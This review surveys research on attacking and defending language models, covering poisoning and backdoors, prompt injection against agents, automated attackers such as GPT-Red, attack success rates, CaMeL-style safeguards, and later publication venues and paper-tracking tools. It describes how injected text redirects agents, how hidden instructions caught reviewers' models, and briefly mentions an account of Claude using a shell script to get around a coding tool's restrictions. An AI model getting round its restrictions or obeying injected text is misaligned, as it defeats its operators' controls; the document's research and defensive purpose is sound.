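| Resistance to fine-tuning | Further training can't restore a dangerous ability | Unclear data, changing models |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Tampered data don't change the model's behaviour | None |
| Prompt injection | Outside text can't redirect an agent | Unclear data |
| Membership inference | Nobody can tell whether a text was in the training data | Unlimited attackers, attack search, unprincipled defences |
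| Unlearning | The model loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest | Changing models |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and anyone who has the model's parameters can do it. An attacker who can fine-tune is much stronger than one who only writes prompts, because they can change both the input and the model. Testing a defence against this attacker is also harder, because the tester has to search over the parameters, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the values in an input, and has more settings to get wrong. Rando and colleagues report that attacks that change both the input and the model have already broken many recent defences.

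Poisoning is the only area with every difficulty on the list. A backdoor in an image classifier links a trigger to a label, but someone attacking a chatbot may want something vaguer, such as misinformation on some subject. Language models are also trained in several stages, and the developer's later training can overwrite what an attacker planted earlier. To measure the effect of poisoning properly, a researcher would train one model on poisoned data and another on clean data, but a single training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

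The same cost rules out the best test of membership inference, which compares models trained with and without a given record. Membership is also hard to define, because the same content often appears in many places online. A model may be able to summarise the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia articles without being trained on the books. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have tried to collect texts afterwards that can't have been in it. These texts often differ from the training data in other ways. If they are all newer, for example, an attack can score well just by detecting references to recent events.

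A developer could avoid this mistake by randomly splitting a batch of similar documents before training, then training on one half and holding back the other. The two halves would differ only by chance, though copies of the held-back documents elsewhere on the web could still end up in the training data. Outsiders can't run this test unless the developer cooperates.

Unlearning started with a precise definition. If A is the training procedure, D the data and x one record, then an unlearning method U should produce a model that nobody can distinguish from one that never saw x:

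$$U(A(D),\, x) \ \approx\ A(D \setminus \{x\})$$

The simplest exact solution is to retrain the model without x. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge that helps people build biological weapons, while keeping the virology that a doctor needs. Those subjects are spread over many documents and overlap with harmless ones, so there is no obvious set of documents to remove from D. A model may also retain a fact that it no longer states. Researchers have recovered supposedly erased knowledge. They are allowed to use fine-tuning because the aim is to protect against people who have the model's parameters.

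### Can machines find the attacks?

Gradient methods work poorly on text because a word can't change by 8/255, as a pixel can. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the pieces in which it reads text. An attacker who may add 20 tokens has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, strings to choose from, and gradients don't reliably show which change would improve a string. The attacker also lacks a formula for "harmful", so early methods used a substitute goal, usually a reply that opens with words of agreement. According to Rando and colleagues, these searches did little better than random guessing, and people wrote the best attacks.

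Adversarial training works as a defence for image models because a program can produce a nearly worst-case example for every batch. If only people can find strong attacks on a language model, its developer can train it only on attacks that people have already found.

By 2026, automated search for attacks had improved a great deal. *Claudini* used agents to write better gradient-based attack algorithms, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-Red* described a language model trained only to attack other models. OpenAI trained the attacker and defenders together through self-play, rewarding the attacker for causing a genuine failure and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. The training used computing power comparable to that of some of the company's largest post-training runs.

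OpenAI then recreated the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios GPT-Red hadn't been trained on. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to lower a price, order an expensive item and price it too low, and cancel another customer's order.

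So the claim that human attackers beat automated ones no longer holds for prompt injection, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources. The comparison doesn't include how much effort each side spent on a scenario, and a difference in effort could explain part of the gap. But *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier automated methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, never get past the leading models and therefore receive no reward to learn from.

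Even a strong attacker shows only that a model fails, not how close the attack is to the worst possible one. OpenAI says that further self-play kept finding new kinds of attack that beat existing models, so the search was evidently incomplete. The company also keeps GPT-Red private to prevent criminals from using it, which is sensible but means that other researchers can't test their own defences with it.

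Schwinn and colleagues were too pessimistic about independent testing of defences for language models. They expected few outsiders to attempt it, because large models are expensive to run and attacks take so much work, but eight months later Nasr and colleagues broke 12 such defences.

### Attack rates on deployed models

Newer models seem harder to attack. The security company Gray Swan held a contest in late 2025 with government institutes and several developers, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates may overstate the danger from a single message, because the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of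 them.

The contest also gives reasons to doubt how deep the improvement goes. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants weren't running out of attacks. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while those that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the strongest model can therefore beat many of the others with little extra work. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rate and score on a hard science test was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models.

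Success rates per attempt can also mislead. In another Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and more than 99%. The real figures are lower, presumably because attacks succeed quickly in some cases and keep failing in others. A company would want to know which cases are most vulnerable.

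The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 come from the system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Allowing 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on.

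Later models did much better. The first row below comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online digest of Anthropic's results, the second from The Decoder and the third from OpenAI:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Injections in a browser, no added safeguards | Opus 4.6: 80.41% | Mythos Preview: 0.68% |
| Gray Swan injections, 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
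| Disguised requests for cyberattack help, share not refused | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

The Decoder adds that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. People designed those scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of real situations, and a real attacker will look for one the designers didn't think of. Even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence.

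OpenAI's results depend heavily on where the attack comes from. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are sent through the chat. For instructions hidden in outside material, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 3.77%, about 75 times as high. By October, the next model's failure rates were 0.01% for direct injections and 2.87% for indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

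OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% is less impressive than it looks: it measures resistance to an attacker the model had already been trained against. An adaptive test would involve training a new GPT-Red against the finished model and then counting the failures.

Independent testers still find attacks that work. *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark built around long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, just as developers have a reason to stress their progress. But one confirmed success is enough to show that some attacks still work.

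Rando and colleagues accepted that newer models might be better on average, but argued that resistance to the worst case had barely improved. Given the results of 2026, "no progress" is too strong, since an attacker who once needed a few tries in a browser may now need a great many, which costs money and gives the defender time to notice. But a model that fails 2% of the time after 15 attempts isn't secure if an attacker can send the same web page to a million agents.

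### Restricting the agent

Prompt injection works because a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as the main cause of both jailbreaks and indirect injections. Training teaches a model to guess which parts of its input to obey, and it will sometimes guess wrong. Another approach is to design the surrounding software so that a wrong guess does little harm. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs because the same attacks worked on many models.

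CaMeL is a well-known example. It divides the work in this way:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A second model reads the outside material and extracts the values that the program needs, such as a date or an address. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a set of rules before any step that could cause harm, such as sending a file.

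Write u for the user's request, d for the outside text and π for the plan. The design then guarantees that

$$\pi(u, d) = \pi(u, d') \quad \text{for all texts } d \text{ and } d'$$

No wording can add a step to the plan. This is the kind of principled defence that Rando and colleagues say the field lacks, and it does not depend on any limit on the attacker.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a meeting's minutes to everyone who attended. Instructions hidden in the minutes can't make the agent delete files, because the plan contains no such step. They might still cause the second model to add a stranger to the list of attendees. The rules in step 3 have to catch that, for example by requiring the user to confirm any address from outside the company. A false statement in a document can also end up in a summary, since the summary is supposed to depend on the document.

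This design makes agents less flexible. If a user says "do whatever my boss's latest email asks", the right plan depends on outside text, which the design doesn't allow. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers work by James Peters-Gill and colleagues that extends the design to groups of agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded on one benchmark, and on another the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with separate safeguards on each agent. That loss seems modest, though benchmark tasks may be more predictable than office work.

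Zero successful attacks is stronger evidence of security for a design like this than for a trained model, because the result follows from how the software works rather than from a search that found no attacks. This assumes that the software has no bugs and that its rules are good.

Some products already use a weaker form of the idea. Blockchain News describes a mechanism called Safe Url in OpenAI's products that checks for attempts to send conversation data to a third party. It either shows the user the data that would be sent and requires confirmation, or blocks the transfer. An attack may still fool the model, but the data aren't sent unless the user approves the transfer without reading what it contains.

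None of this helps against jailbreaks. There the attacker *is* the user, whose request the planning model is supposed to follow.

### Layers of safeguards and changing models

Companies combine several imperfect defences against jailbreaks. OpenAI uses a model trained to refuse, separate classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and replies, and later checks for suspicious accounts. When Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 detect certain topics, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards take effect in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests they catch are harmless.

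If each of three layers of defense misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But the misses may not be independent, because an attacker who studies the system will look for inputs that fool every layer. In the worst case, any input that fools one layer also fools the others, and 10% of attacks still get through. The true rate could be anywhere between these two figures, and measuring it requires an adaptive attack on the whole system.

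Schwinn and colleagues argue that filters may work better for language models than for image classifiers. Attempts to detect tiny pixel changes mostly failed, but a second model can read the meaning of text, and a filter can also check the reply before the user sees it. Rando and colleagues agree that layers of defenses protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly study systems that are complicated and secret. They say this has led to serious breaches in other branches of security.

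Robustness is harder to study when companies keep changing their models. In 2023, researchers found attacks on open models that also worked on the largest commercial ones, and some of the commercial models later became resistant to them. Schwinn and colleagues remark that outsiders can't tell whether the companies fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked those attacks. And no one can repeat an experiment on a version that the company has withdrawn.

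Gray Swan's contest is a partial answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest had run six rounds by August 2026, and its organisers plan new scenarios and the latest models for each. This keeps the test current, but a lower attack rate in a later round could come from better models, harder scenarios or less skilled contestants. Rerunning a few old models in every round would help separate these causes.

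Much of the other research on agents is hard to compare. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had released code, data or other material. The 22 measured success in different ways, and few tested defences against adaptive attacks. Most concerned a single agent, and fewer covered groups of agents or attacks that stay in an agent's memory and take effect much later. The 22 studies aren't a random sample, so other research may fill some of these gaps.

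### Smaller problems with clear answers

Rando and colleagues want each paper to say which of two purposes it serves. If the purpose is to expose a real danger, a demonstration can be valuable even when nobody can define harm exactly. If the purpose is scientific understanding, they recommend a formal problem that is small enough to measure. Schwinn and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions separately, make more specific suggestions:

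- Test one narrow kind of harm at a time. A program can detect slurs in a reply far more reliably than a judge can detect "harm" in general.
- Train a model to hide a key unless it receives a secret input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists, and can check the reply for the key.
- Use open models, fixed versions and shared code. For commercial models, companies could offer researchers access to a version that stays the same for a guaranteed period.

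*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a shared toolbox for research on language model robustness, is a step towards the third.

The obvious objection is that the field has already tried this with small changes to images. That formal problem remains unsolved after more than a decade, and the best solutions often fail against other kinds of change. Schwinn and colleagues admit that simplified tests can leave out what matters, and that people working directly on commercial chatbots have found simple weaknesses that automatic attacks failed to expose. They also consider that models may change so fast that solutions to small problems become obsolete.

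In image research, robust accuracy rose from 44% to 74% on a fixed set of pictures, and anyone with the models can check this. In a comparable test for jailbreaks, developers would hide a key in a model, publish the model's parameters and explain the defence. The defence would count as progress if attackers with ten times as much compute did hardly any better, and as a failure if they extracted the key after a week.

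Prompt injection researchers could try to build an agent that has a guarantee like CaMeL's and completes as many tasks as an unprotected agent. For fine-tuning, researchers could measure how much training it takes to restore a dangerous ability, and compare that with the training needed by a similar model that never had it. If restoring the ability takes much less training, the ability was only hidden. Unlearning researchers can train one small model with the chosen documents and another without them, then apply unlearning to the first and see whether it behaves like the second. A university could afford these experiments, and none of them needs a judge to decide what is harmful.

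## Where the research is published

A university team that ran one of those experiments would probably submit its paper to a conference. The leading computer science conferences review and publish full papers, much as journals do, whereas conferences in most sciences are places to give talks. The team could submit to a machine learning conference, where reviewers look mainly for new methods, theory and benchmarks, or to a security conference, where reviewers want a threat model and an attack that matters outside the laboratory.

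| Venue | Community | Papers usually due | Usually held |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | May | December |
| ICML | Machine learning | January | July |
| ICLR | Machine learning | September | April or May |
| CVPR | Computer vision | November | June |
| IEEE S&P | Security | June and November | May |
| USENIX Security | Security | August and January | August |
| ACM CCS | Security | January and April | October or November |
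| NDSS | Security | Spring and summer | February |
| IEEE SaTML | Both | September | March or April |
| AISec workshop | Both | Summer | With ACM CCS |

The conference months vary slightly from year to year. The next ICML runs from 31 July to 6 August, according to *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* by Huang, Mairal and colleagues.

### Machine learning conferences

These conferences have grown very large. ICML received 24,661 main-track papers in 2026 and accepted 6,552, or 26.6% (ICML, 2026). In 2025 it received 12,107 and accepted 3,260, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. Submissions and acceptances both roughly doubled, so the acceptance rate hardly changed. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, or 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

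Acceptance rates are hard to compare because they depend on which papers the organisers count. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 papers, or 27.4%. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers before a decision, and the organisers rejected another 779 for breaking rules on procedure or content. Of the papers that stayed in until the end, ICLR accepted 38.9%.

Authors also have to pick the right track. NeurIPS has separate calls for its main track, for evaluations and datasets, and for position papers, which argue for a view. Papers can't be moved between tracks. A new robustness benchmark would usually belong in the evaluations and datasets track. ICML also takes position papers, including the one by Rando and colleagues.

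ICML's submission deadline was 28 January 2026, and decisions came on 30 April, about ten weeks before the conference. NeurIPS takes longer, with a deadline of 6 May, decisions on 24 September and meetings in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris between 6 and 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). That is a long wait in language model research. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so an outside team that met the NeurIPS deadline couldn't have tested it in its submission.

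### Security conferences

The four leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They are much smaller than the leading machine learning conferences. NDSS accepted 265 papers for 2026. USENIX Security accepted 246 of 1,316 papers (18.7%) in 2021, compared with 85 of 522 in 2017, according to MyHuiban's *Información de la conferencia*.

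For its 2027 conference, USENIX requires every paper on the security of machine learning to include a threat model that covers who the attackers are, which parts of the system they can reach, and how general and practical the attack is. A paper about robustness must also involve an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system's performance. Papers mainly about noisy data or misleading cues are out of scope, and the organisers reject such papers without a full review.

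Under these rules, USENIX in effect separates the two fields by whether there is an attacker. It would reject without review a study of an X-ray model that fails at a new hospital, however good the study was, but would welcome one on membership inference or model theft.

Counting the papers each conference publishes on these subjects is hard because the organisers' categories don't match them. USENIX tells authors to file an attack on a phishing detector under web security rather than the security of machine learning, so a count of the machine learning category would miss some evasion attacks of the kind that started the field. ICML has a similar problem. Hugging Face's list of its 2026 papers, which has 84 subject areas, puts an attack on language models under safety, and two papers on distribution shift under language models and robotics. Finding a reliable share means going through the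 papers one by one, as Apruzzese and colleagues did to find their 88.

Security conferences take papers in two or more rounds a year and often publish them before the conference. IEEE gives authors a month after acceptance to send a final copy, then immediately puts the paper online for free. AI Scholar's *2026 47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* gives dates of June to September 2025 for the first round, so a paper could appear about seven months before its authors presented it in May. On USENIX's timetable for 2027, first-round papers come out just under five months after submission, and second-round papers come out on the first day of the conference, six and a half months after their deadline.

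### Rules on code and data

Machine learning conferences encourage authors to release their code but generally don't require it for acceptance. Security conferences are stricter about artifacts, meaning the code, data and models behind a paper. For 2026, USENIX accepted a paper only if its authors put these in a permanent archive or gave the reviewers a convincing reason not to. A personal website or GitHub page wasn't enough. Authors could restrict access to sensitive material, such as a working exploit, but had to make the rest public.

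For 2027, authors have to supply the artifacts within three days of the paper deadline and can't change them during review. This should help reviewers see what the experiments really did.

The compulsory check covers only whether the artifacts are available and complete. Authors can also request an optional check, in which a committee tests whether the code runs and gives the published results. The statistics page *USENIX Security* lists 142 artifacts for 2024, and the committee reproduced the results for 99 of them. For 2025, when sharing was compulsory, it lists 394, and the committee reproduced the results for 150. So the rule brought in much more code, but the committee didn't reproduce the results for most of it. The other 244 artifacts didn't necessarily fail, since many of their authors may never have requested the optional check.

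Checking code takes volunteers a lot of time, and Heye and colleagues tested whether a language model agent could do some of the work. The agent set up 28% of the artifacts that people had been able to run. Even a perfect agent would only repeat the original experiment, including any weak attacks it used. USENIX has also stopped accepting replication papers for 2027, which seems a pity in a field where so many results have failed when others tested them.

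### The same subject in two kinds of paper

Two attack papers from 2026 show how differently the communities write. *REALISTA*, by Buyun Liang and colleagues, appeared at ICML. It looks for rewordings of a prompt that keep its meaning but make a language model state falsehoods. The abstract treats this as constrained optimisation and presents the attack as a way to evaluate how reliable models are. The method combines several harmless edits and continuously adjusts the amount of each, so it can make small changes as attacks on images do.

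The title of the NDSS paper on NetMasquerade, *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, describes most of the paper's threat model, including the attacker's goal, what the attacker can see and the target system. "Hard-label" means that the attacker sees only the detector's verdict and not its score. Conference Intel summarises the paper in *Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium 2026*.

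*REALISTA* would have had to explain at a security conference who would send such prompts and what that person would gain, since a user who tricks a chatbot into a false statement mostly misleads themselves. If *NetMasquerade* had been submitted to ICML, reviewers would probably have asked whether the search method was new and whether it worked on other kinds of data.

The contrast is sharper for distribution shift. *Beyond Reactivity*, an ICML paper by Xinyu Liu and Jun Wu, builds on a statistical method that guarantees how often a language model's statements will be correct. The guarantee assumes, roughly, that new questions resemble earlier ones, so the paper adjusts the method as the questions change. At NDSS, Xinhao Deng presented Proteus, which deals with shift in website fingerprinting, an attack that uses a classifier to guess which sites a person is visiting from their encrypted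 traffic. The classifier gets worse as traffic patterns drift. Proteus adapts to the drift, and this robustness helps the attacker and makes people less safe.

### Venues for both communities

The AISec workshop has brought the two groups together the longest. It takes place alongside CCS and reached its 18th edition in 2025, according to RankDBLP. It has run annually since 2008, five years before Szegedy and colleagues put their altered photographs online. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which began in 2023, is a full conference on the same mix of subjects. Papers on adversarial machine learning don't have to compete there with thousands of papers on image generation or robots, and the reviewers are more likely to know the history of broken defences.

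Other workshops on robustness may run one year and not the next. ICML had 44 workshops in 2026, and NeurIPS (2026) selects its workshops each year from competing proposals, which reviewers judge on scientific merit and broader impact. Workshops are good places to find early results. Most workshops at machine learning conferences don't publish formal proceedings, so authors can submit a fuller version to a conference later, and that version is the one to cite.

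### Journals

Journals matter most on the statistical side. Huber published his 1964 estimator in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, a predecessor of the *Annals of Statistics*. Work on distributionally robust optimisation often appears in journals of operations research and mathematical programming. Reviewers for these journals expect complete proofs and take longer. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) numbers its papers by year of submission, so *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, which classifies the ways training data can go wrong, has a 2024 number but appeared in the 2026 volume.

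*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is closer to the conferences in style but accepts papers all year. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. Papers don't have to be strikingly new, so the journal suits careful retests and negative results, and it has a special certification for work on reproducibility. It also features work on attacks, such as *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* in April 2026, which disrupts a network by flipping the signs of some of its stored numbers (TMLR, 2026).

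Some journal papers are also presented at conferences. The NeurIPS journal track for 2026 has 88 papers, 64 from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. About ten concern attacks, shifted data or corrupted data, judging by their titles (NeurIPS, 2026). Only two are clearly about attacks, one on detecting poisoned training samples and one on detecting malicious prompts.

### What peer review adds

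Reviewers at good conferences have accepted many defences that later failed, including the seven at ICLR 2018 that relied on masked gradients and all thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020. This isn't surprising, because reviewers have little time and getting a defence's code to run can take hours. ICML gave them four weeks in 2026. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each, on top of their ordinary jobs.

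Acceptance normally means that a few reviewers found a paper's tests convincing, not that anyone tried to break its defence. Even without running code, reviewers can ask for a threat model, an adaptive attack and the undefended model's score, and can check the results for signs of gradient masking. Their requests probably helped make adaptive attacks a normal part of defence papers.

Growth has made this harder. Area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, do much of the extra work. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao (2026) reports having to handle 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and giving up weekends to do it. In *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) blame part of the volume on "thinly sliced contributions", many papers with small variations on one theme, and think generative AI has made the problem worse. USENIX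 now limits each author to seven papers per round. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) announced a trial in which area chairs summarise the reviews before authors reply, so that authors know which objections matter.

Some reviewers have handed the work to language models. ICML had two policies in 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models at all, and the other let them use the models to understand a paper or polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken these rules when reviewing other papers.

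The organisers caught them with an indirect prompt injection. They hid instructions in the papers they sent out, telling any language model to add telltale signs to its review. This would have missed reviewers who noticed and deleted the signs, or whose model ignored the instructions, so 497 is probably an undercount. Authors could use the same trick to get their papers praised. Heye and colleagues list manipulated input among the problems researchers need to solve before conferences rely on automated review.

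ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written, leaving people to judge their quality. It also used software to look for references to papers that don't exist. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title, so ICLR rejected a suspect paper only after at least three people had checked it.

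At the same conference, someone exploited an ordinary security flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. People then reported threats and attempted collusion, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. ICLR restored every score to its pre-discussion value and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to judge how the discussion would have ended. The organisers found that acceptances followed the reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it can't show that each paper got the decision it would have had without the leak.

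### Preprints and reports

Most of this research appears first on arXiv, a free archive where moderators check that a paper is on topic but don't peer-review it. Authors choose a main category and can add others. The relevant categories are cs.LG for machine learning, cs.CR for security, stat.ML for statistical work, cs.CV for vision and cs.CL for language. A paper about an attack on an image classifier could reasonably have cs.LG, cs.CR or cs.CV as its main category, so a reader who looks at only one will miss relevant work.

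A preprint can appear months before the conference version, but many go online only after the paper has been accepted. Of the first 28 papers in Hugging Face's ICML list, 24 have a preprint. Fourteen of these went online before ICML announced its decisions at the end of April, including eight in February, just after the submission deadline. The other ten went online in May or June, after ICML had accepted the papers. The sample is tiny and drawn from all of machine learning, but it suggests that a recent preprint may already have passed review, so its status is worth checking.

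Developers usually publish system cards when they release a model. These reports can contain results that no outsider could have produced yet, such as attack success rates with and without the company's extra safeguards. But the company chooses which tests to run and what to leave out, and the reports don't go through conference peer review. Government bodies also publish their own documents, such as NIST's taxonomy, which is more useful for checking what a term means than for finding the latest results.

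### Contests as a form of publication

In a contest, someone other than its author attacks each defence, which reviewers rarely have time to do. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised an early contest for the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS). Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain the reasoning in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. A new attack may succeed because it is strong or because its author set up the defence badly, and a new defence may hold only because nobody has tried the right attack. These alternative explanations are less likely when independent teams write the attacks and defences and both sides want to win.

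The organisers collected photographs that had never been in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants 1,000 pictures to practise on and kept 5,000 secret for the final. They then ran every attack *a* on every picture *x* and gave the results to every defence *d*, which earned a point for each correct label *y*:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{a}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[d(a(x)) = y\big]$$

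A defence raises this score by withstanding many attacks, but a real attacker needs only one that works. Suppose 90 of 100 entries are weak attacks and 10 are strong. A defence that withstands all the weak ones and none of the strong ones scores 90%, but anyone who picked a strong attack would beat it every time.

The attacking teams also couldn't adapt to a particular defence. The winning defence removed noise from each picture before classifying it. Kurakin and colleagues report that this approach can work against attackers who don't know about it, but that similar defences have failed against attackers who do. The winner wouldn't have met the standard that researchers now apply.

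Recent contests come closer to that standard. In the contest Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025, and in Gray Swan's 2025 and 2026 rounds, people attacked working systems, saw what happened and tried again. The organisers published the results as papers, and the hundreds of entrants in effect acted as reviewers. NeurIPS still has its own competition track, and the subjects of the contests it accepted in July 2026 include agents.

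## How to follow new results

By August 2019 there were over 1,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, with more than one added each day, according to the abstract of Carlini's talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019). Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A research group at Waseda University planned to continue the list, according to the university's *New pages*. By 1 September 2026 the university had counted 2,806 more papers, about eight a day, which would take about eight hours to read every day at an hour per paper.

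Those eight are already a small selection. The arXiv index *Authors and titles for October 2025* lists 15,237 computer science entries, so papers on adversarial examples make up roughly 1.6% of the total. A reader needs a way to find these papers and a sound basis for skipping most of them.

### How the lists choose papers

Waseda's list comes from a simple classifier, a close relative of the word-counting spam filters of the early 2000s. It gives a word more weight if a paper uses it often and few other papers use it at all, a method called TF-IDF. Logistic regression then adds up the evidence and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The usual form is

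$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_{w} \beta_w\, t_w \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here t is the number of times word w occurs in the paper, and n is how many of the N papers contain it. The group learned the weights β and the constant b by training the classifier on Carlini's 13,697 entries. The group lists every paper that scores at least 40%.

On papers held back from training, the classifier has an AUC of 0.998, which means that a randomly chosen paper that belongs on the list scores higher than one that doesn't 99.8% of the time. The list can still have many wrong entries, because only a few hundred of the 15,000 papers belong on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 240 of a month's 15,000 papers belong on the list, and that the threshold catches 95% of these and lets in 0.5% of the others. The list would then have 228 correct entries and 74 wrong ones, so about a quarter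 of its entries would be off the subject.

The August 2026 list has 226 papers, and those near the threshold include both relevant and irrelevant ones. A game theory paper on dividing resources between contests scored 40%, and a paper on training image generators, which uses "adversarial" in a different sense, scored 41%. LongPIBench, a prompt injection benchmark that plainly belongs, also scored 41%. Raising the threshold to 45% would remove all three.

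The score measures how much a paper resembles Carlini's past choices, not its quality or importance. Carlini (2018) called the original list "unfiltered", so it didn't select for quality either. The classifier is also subject to distribution shift, because its examples end in 2025 and the vocabulary keeps changing. Three August papers on attacks through agent "skills" (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a task) scored only 48% to 53%. A paper on attacking a new kind of system might use so few of the old words that it scores below 40%.

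Both lists leave out most work on natural shift. Waseda's list includes a few such papers, such as one on unfamiliar subtypes of data (50%) and one on distributionally robust learning (45%), but it isn't a reliable source for new results on topics like X-ray models at new hospitals.

Other lists are useful for narrower purposes:

- Waseda University's second list covers attacks on cars, drones and robots and goes back to 2013.
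- Lorenz (2024) offers a list of adversarial example papers, with abstracts, as a data file. This suits someone who wants to build their own filter, though Lorenz still labels the page "under construction".
- A GitHub list by the Trustworthy-AI-Group ran to November 2025, according to SourcePulse's *Adversarial_Examples_Papers by Trustworthy-AI-Group*, and takes suggestions for missing papers by email.
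- The *‘adversarial examples’ directory* on Gwern's website mixes papers with blog posts and users' own accounts, such as one about Claude using a shell script to get around a coding tool's restrictions.

Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, has an LLM Security Database that sorts weaknesses in 803 language models by type, such as jailbreaks, poisoning and leaked prompts. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) took 932 papers from it. The database is useful for looking up a known kind of attack, but Promptfoo doesn't publish formal rules for including papers, so a topic's absence is weak evidence that nobody has studied it.

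### What each tool is good for

| Tool | Use it to | State of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Waseda's list | Notice new attacks and defences | Weekly updates, last seen 1 September 2026 |
| Promptfoo's database | Look up attacks on language models | Papers up to the first half of 2026 |
| RobustBench | Compare image classifiers under the same attacks | Newest entries from 2024, as of April 2026 |
| Papers with Code | Find scores in many areas of AI | Closed July 2025, new version since May 2026 |
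| NIST's taxonomy | Check what a term means | March 2025 edition still current in December 2026 |
| MITRE ATLAS | See how attacks on working systems unfolded | Version 5.3.0 by April 2026 |
| Citation alerts | Learn that someone has retested a result | Automatic |

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, changes slowly, which is useful in a reference for terms. According to the report's web page, NIST posted a corrected file in April 2025 and plans a later revision to fix an error found that June. Anyone who quotes a definition should therefore give the edition.

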